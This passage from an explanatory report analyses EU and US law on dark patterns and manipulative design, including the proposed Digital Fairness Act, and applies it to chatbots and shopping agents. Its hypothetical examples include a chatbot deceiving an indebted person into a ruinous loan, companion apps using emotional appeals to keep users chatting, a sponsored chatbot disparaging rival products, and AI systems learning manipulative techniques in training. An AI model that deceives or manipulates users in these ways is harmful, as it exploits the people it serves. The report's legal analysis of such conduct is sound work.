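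| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that changes a decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
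| US ban on unfair practices | Most businesses | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Most businesses | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice |
| US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (2010) | Online sellers of automatically renewing plans | Unclear terms, charging without informed consent, or no simple way to stop the charges |

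The 2005 directive comes closest to defining the line between pressure and coercion. It lists "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract or switching to another trader among the signs of an aggressive practice. It doesn't set a maximum number of clicks, so an authority has to judge whether the barriers are disproportionate.

Two limits make Article 25 of the Digital Services Act narrower than it sounds. It applies only to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. That definition clearly covers social networks but fits private chatbot conversations poorly. The article also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or EU data protection law, so many dark patterns in shops and consent banners fall under those older laws. The Commission's preliminary case against TikTok's design relies on the Act's rules for very large platforms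 rather than on Article 25.

The AI Act covers chatbots of every kind, but its threshold is much higher. A regulator has to link the technique to an impaired decision, and that decision to significant harm. A chatbot that steers someone towards a seven-dollar book that suits them reasonably well would not meet this threshold, but one that uses deception to steer a person in debt towards a ruinous loan might. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that the ban can cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, so a company cannot always avoid the ban by saying that nobody planned them.

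In the United States, under the FTC's policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. If a chatbot's deception cost ten million customers one dollar each, the FTC could count the whole $10 million. It is less clear that these losses would add up to significant harm under the AI Act. The American test also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, which depends partly on the cost of refusing and on whether they could see what was happening.

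For subscriptions, the 2010 Act gives the FTC a more specific tool, which it used against Amazon. In 2024 the agency also adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required step in the rulemaking process, so the decision did not establish that such a requirement would be unlawful. States have their own rules. California's privacy law, for example, does not recognise consent obtained through a dark pattern, which it defines by its substantial effect on people's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

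### A general ban on manipulative interfaces

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would close several gaps in EU law. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add a chapter on digital services. The rules would cover all traders who target consumers in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text, so its new duties are not yet binding.

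Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) compares this with a similarly worded ban in the Digital Services Act, which covers only platforms. Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, so it could apply to an ordinary shop, a subscription service or a company offering a chatbot.

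Article 25 refers to an interface that deceives or manipulates people. Because Article 10 uses the word "likely", an authority could rely on what a design would probably do, without finding customers it had misled. Controlled experiments could therefore become useful evidence. The test of the identity-protection plan, for instance, showed that a design changed people's decisions even though the plan did not exist.

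The proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). EU guidance already interpreted the old directive this way. Under the proposal, a design that tricks someone into watching another video or staying in a chat could break the law even if the person buys nothing.

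The proposal largely leaves it to the courts to decide what "manipulate" means. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that it describes dark patterns as interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. That description doesn't set a boundary between persuasion and manipulation, which could matter for the sponsored chatbot. Existing EU law already bans search results that hide paid placement, and the ban arguably covers a chatbot's product recommendations. A clear label would solve the problem of hidden payment. If the chatbot then disparaged every rival product, a court would have to decide whether biased advice from an openly sponsored adviser is manipulation or just selling.

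It could also be unclear which law applies. The Digital Services Act gives way to the 2005 directive, and the proposal would replace references to that directive with references to the new regulation. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new regulation would give way to existing laws such as the Digital Services Act where they overlap. Read literally, each law could leave manipulative platform designs to the other. Courts would probably resolve this, but legislators could avoid the problem by stating in one sentence which law takes precedence.

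### The blacklist

A general ban requires an argument about each design. Annex I of the proposal therefore adds a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. An authority would have to show that a company used one of them, but not that it changed anybody's choice. The list includes these practices:

- false claims that a product is almost sold out;
- fake notifications;
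- extras that the trader has already ticked;
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision;
- deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

The first and third examples come from *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also mentions nagging pop-ups. The others come from *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. She points out that existing law often prohibits such designs, but authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and the designs have kept spreading.

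The cookie-banner experiments support putting complicated refusals on the list. Nagging has less evidence behind it.

Many AI suggestions would probably fall outside the blacklist. A chatbot that ends each answer with a new offer does not push users to reverse an earlier decision, because each offer is different. An app that repeatedly prompts users to turn an AI feature back on comes much closer to doing so. The ban on pre-ticked extras seems to target shopping baskets, and a free AI button that users never asked for is not obviously such an extra. Authorities would have to bring such cases under the general ban.

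The Commission could add designs to the list through delegated acts, which do not require a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because designs change quickly, and would extend the power to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional dispute, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a list of absolute bans may be essential. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. For example, a company could not hide a legally required switch behind seven menus.

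### An off switch for addictive features

Two proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban addictive design features for children. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would let adults keep them but require companies to provide a way to turn them off.

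The rule would apply to features that companies design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that they could reasonably foresee having that effect. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, misleading push notifications and "streaks", which are counts of consecutive days of use. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the rule also covers certain interactions with AI. A companion app that makes an emotional appeal whenever someone says goodbye could plausibly qualify, since its maker can foresee that people will stay longer. It is less clear what the off switch would do in such an app. Autoplay is a separate function, but the emotional appeals come from the same model that writes every other reply, so the company would have to change how the chatbot behaves.

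The Commission considered keeping such features off unless people turned them on, but rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told journalists that many adults like these features, and gave streaks for sport or language learning as examples. She said the off switch would have to be "very visible".

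Her argument explains why the Commission did not ban the features, but it does not settle which default to use, because people who like streaks could turn them on if they were off by default. The better argument for leaving them on is that some users would otherwise never discover a feature they would have enjoyed. The evidence on autoplay is mixed, because people who tried Netflix without it disagreed about whether to turn it back on.

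Critics of the proposal think it leaves too much work to users. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants addictive features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears another "stupid cookie banner" on every site and says that technology companies had asked for exactly this approach. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that people could later cite irritation with badly designed controls as a reason to weaken the law, as happened with cookie rules. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not a representative sample.

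Many of these problems would shrink if people could set their preference once, on the phone or in the browser, and every service had to respect it. Farronato and colleagues assessed a similar browser setting for cookies. A single setting would also address van Sparrentak's objection without taking streaks away from people who want them.

Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that if Article 17 permits a feature as long as it has an off switch, a company might argue that the feature cannot be manipulative under Article 10. Parliament and the Council could prevent this argument by stating that an off switch is a minimum requirement and not a defence.

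### AI agents, subscriptions and vulnerable customers

The proposal also covers AI agents that shop for people. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück and a contributor to *Digitalregeln*, says the rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. The Commission also wants traders to be more open about their use of agents.

A user who controls a shopping agent only by approving the finished order would not see whether a default had swayed it, while approving every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A spending limit and a short list of the alternatives the agent rejected might be a reasonable compromise. Article 10 protects consumers from deception and manipulation, so it is unclear whether it covers a shop page that looks fair to people and sways only software. A court could apply the article because the consumer pays for the agent's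 mistake, or decline to because nobody manipulated the consumer.

The proposal is more concrete on subscriptions. Customers could cancel online in a few clicks and would get reminders before a renewal. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer confirmed it at the end. Under that rule, Amazon could not have turned a free Prime trial into a paid membership just because the customer did nothing. Busch praises the rule but notes that it covers only free trials. A company could avoid it by charging one euro for the first month, unless Parliament and the Council close the gap.

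Personalisation would face weaker limits. Traders could not use sensitive data, such as health information, to target advertisements at anyone. They also could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Article 13 would ban personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person belongs to one of these groups. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but that the proposal's article on advertising does not include it.

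This gap matters for chatbots because a conversation may reveal that someone is lonely or exhausted without any health record or known diagnosis. An advertiser who used that information might avoid the specific ban, even though the proposal recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from age or disability. An authority would then have to rely on the general rules about manipulation and undue influence.

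### Fines, and the case that the law is too broad

The Commission wants to investigate the largest cross-border cases itself. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases brought by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

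A maximum fine of 6% of worldwide sales would be roughly $38 billion for Amazon, based on its 2024 sales of about $638 billion. By comparison, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion over Prime in the United States. Actual fines would normally be far below the maximum, but the threat could still deter companies from using misleading screens that would otherwise be profitable.

The Commission expects the proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is about €30 per person in the EU. The figure is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and it includes the value of lost time, so not all of it is money people would keep.

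Business groups object that the rules are too vague or too broad. The German online retailers' association bevh says in a press release, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (APA-OTS, 2026), that undefined legal terms would create new uncertainty. Its lawyer, Elisa Rudolph, complains that traders would have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. The requirement of reasonable certainty should limit that risk, though critics on the other side think it limits the ban too much. The objection about uncertainty is stronger against Article 10, because a designer who wants to obey the law cannot look up how persuasive a screen may be. German press publishers warn of a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

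Meineck (2026) argues in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act is far too soft. He calls its general ban on dark patterns ambitious, provided authorities can enforce it, but would also ban all tracking and profiling for advertising. He finds it inconsistent that the proposal protects vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but not from loot boxes, the paid surprise packages in video games. Busch is more favourable and thinks the new rules fit well into existing law.

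The dispute over breadth is partly about who should bear the uncertainty. With a narrow blacklist, companies know what to avoid but can switch to tricks that aren't on it. A general ban can cover those tricks too, but it leaves honest designers unsure what is allowed. The proposal combines the two, which is sensible if the Commission publishes clear examples and updates the list. Companies would have little time to adapt, however, because the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Under the timetable that accompanies *Digitalregeln*, they are expected to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.
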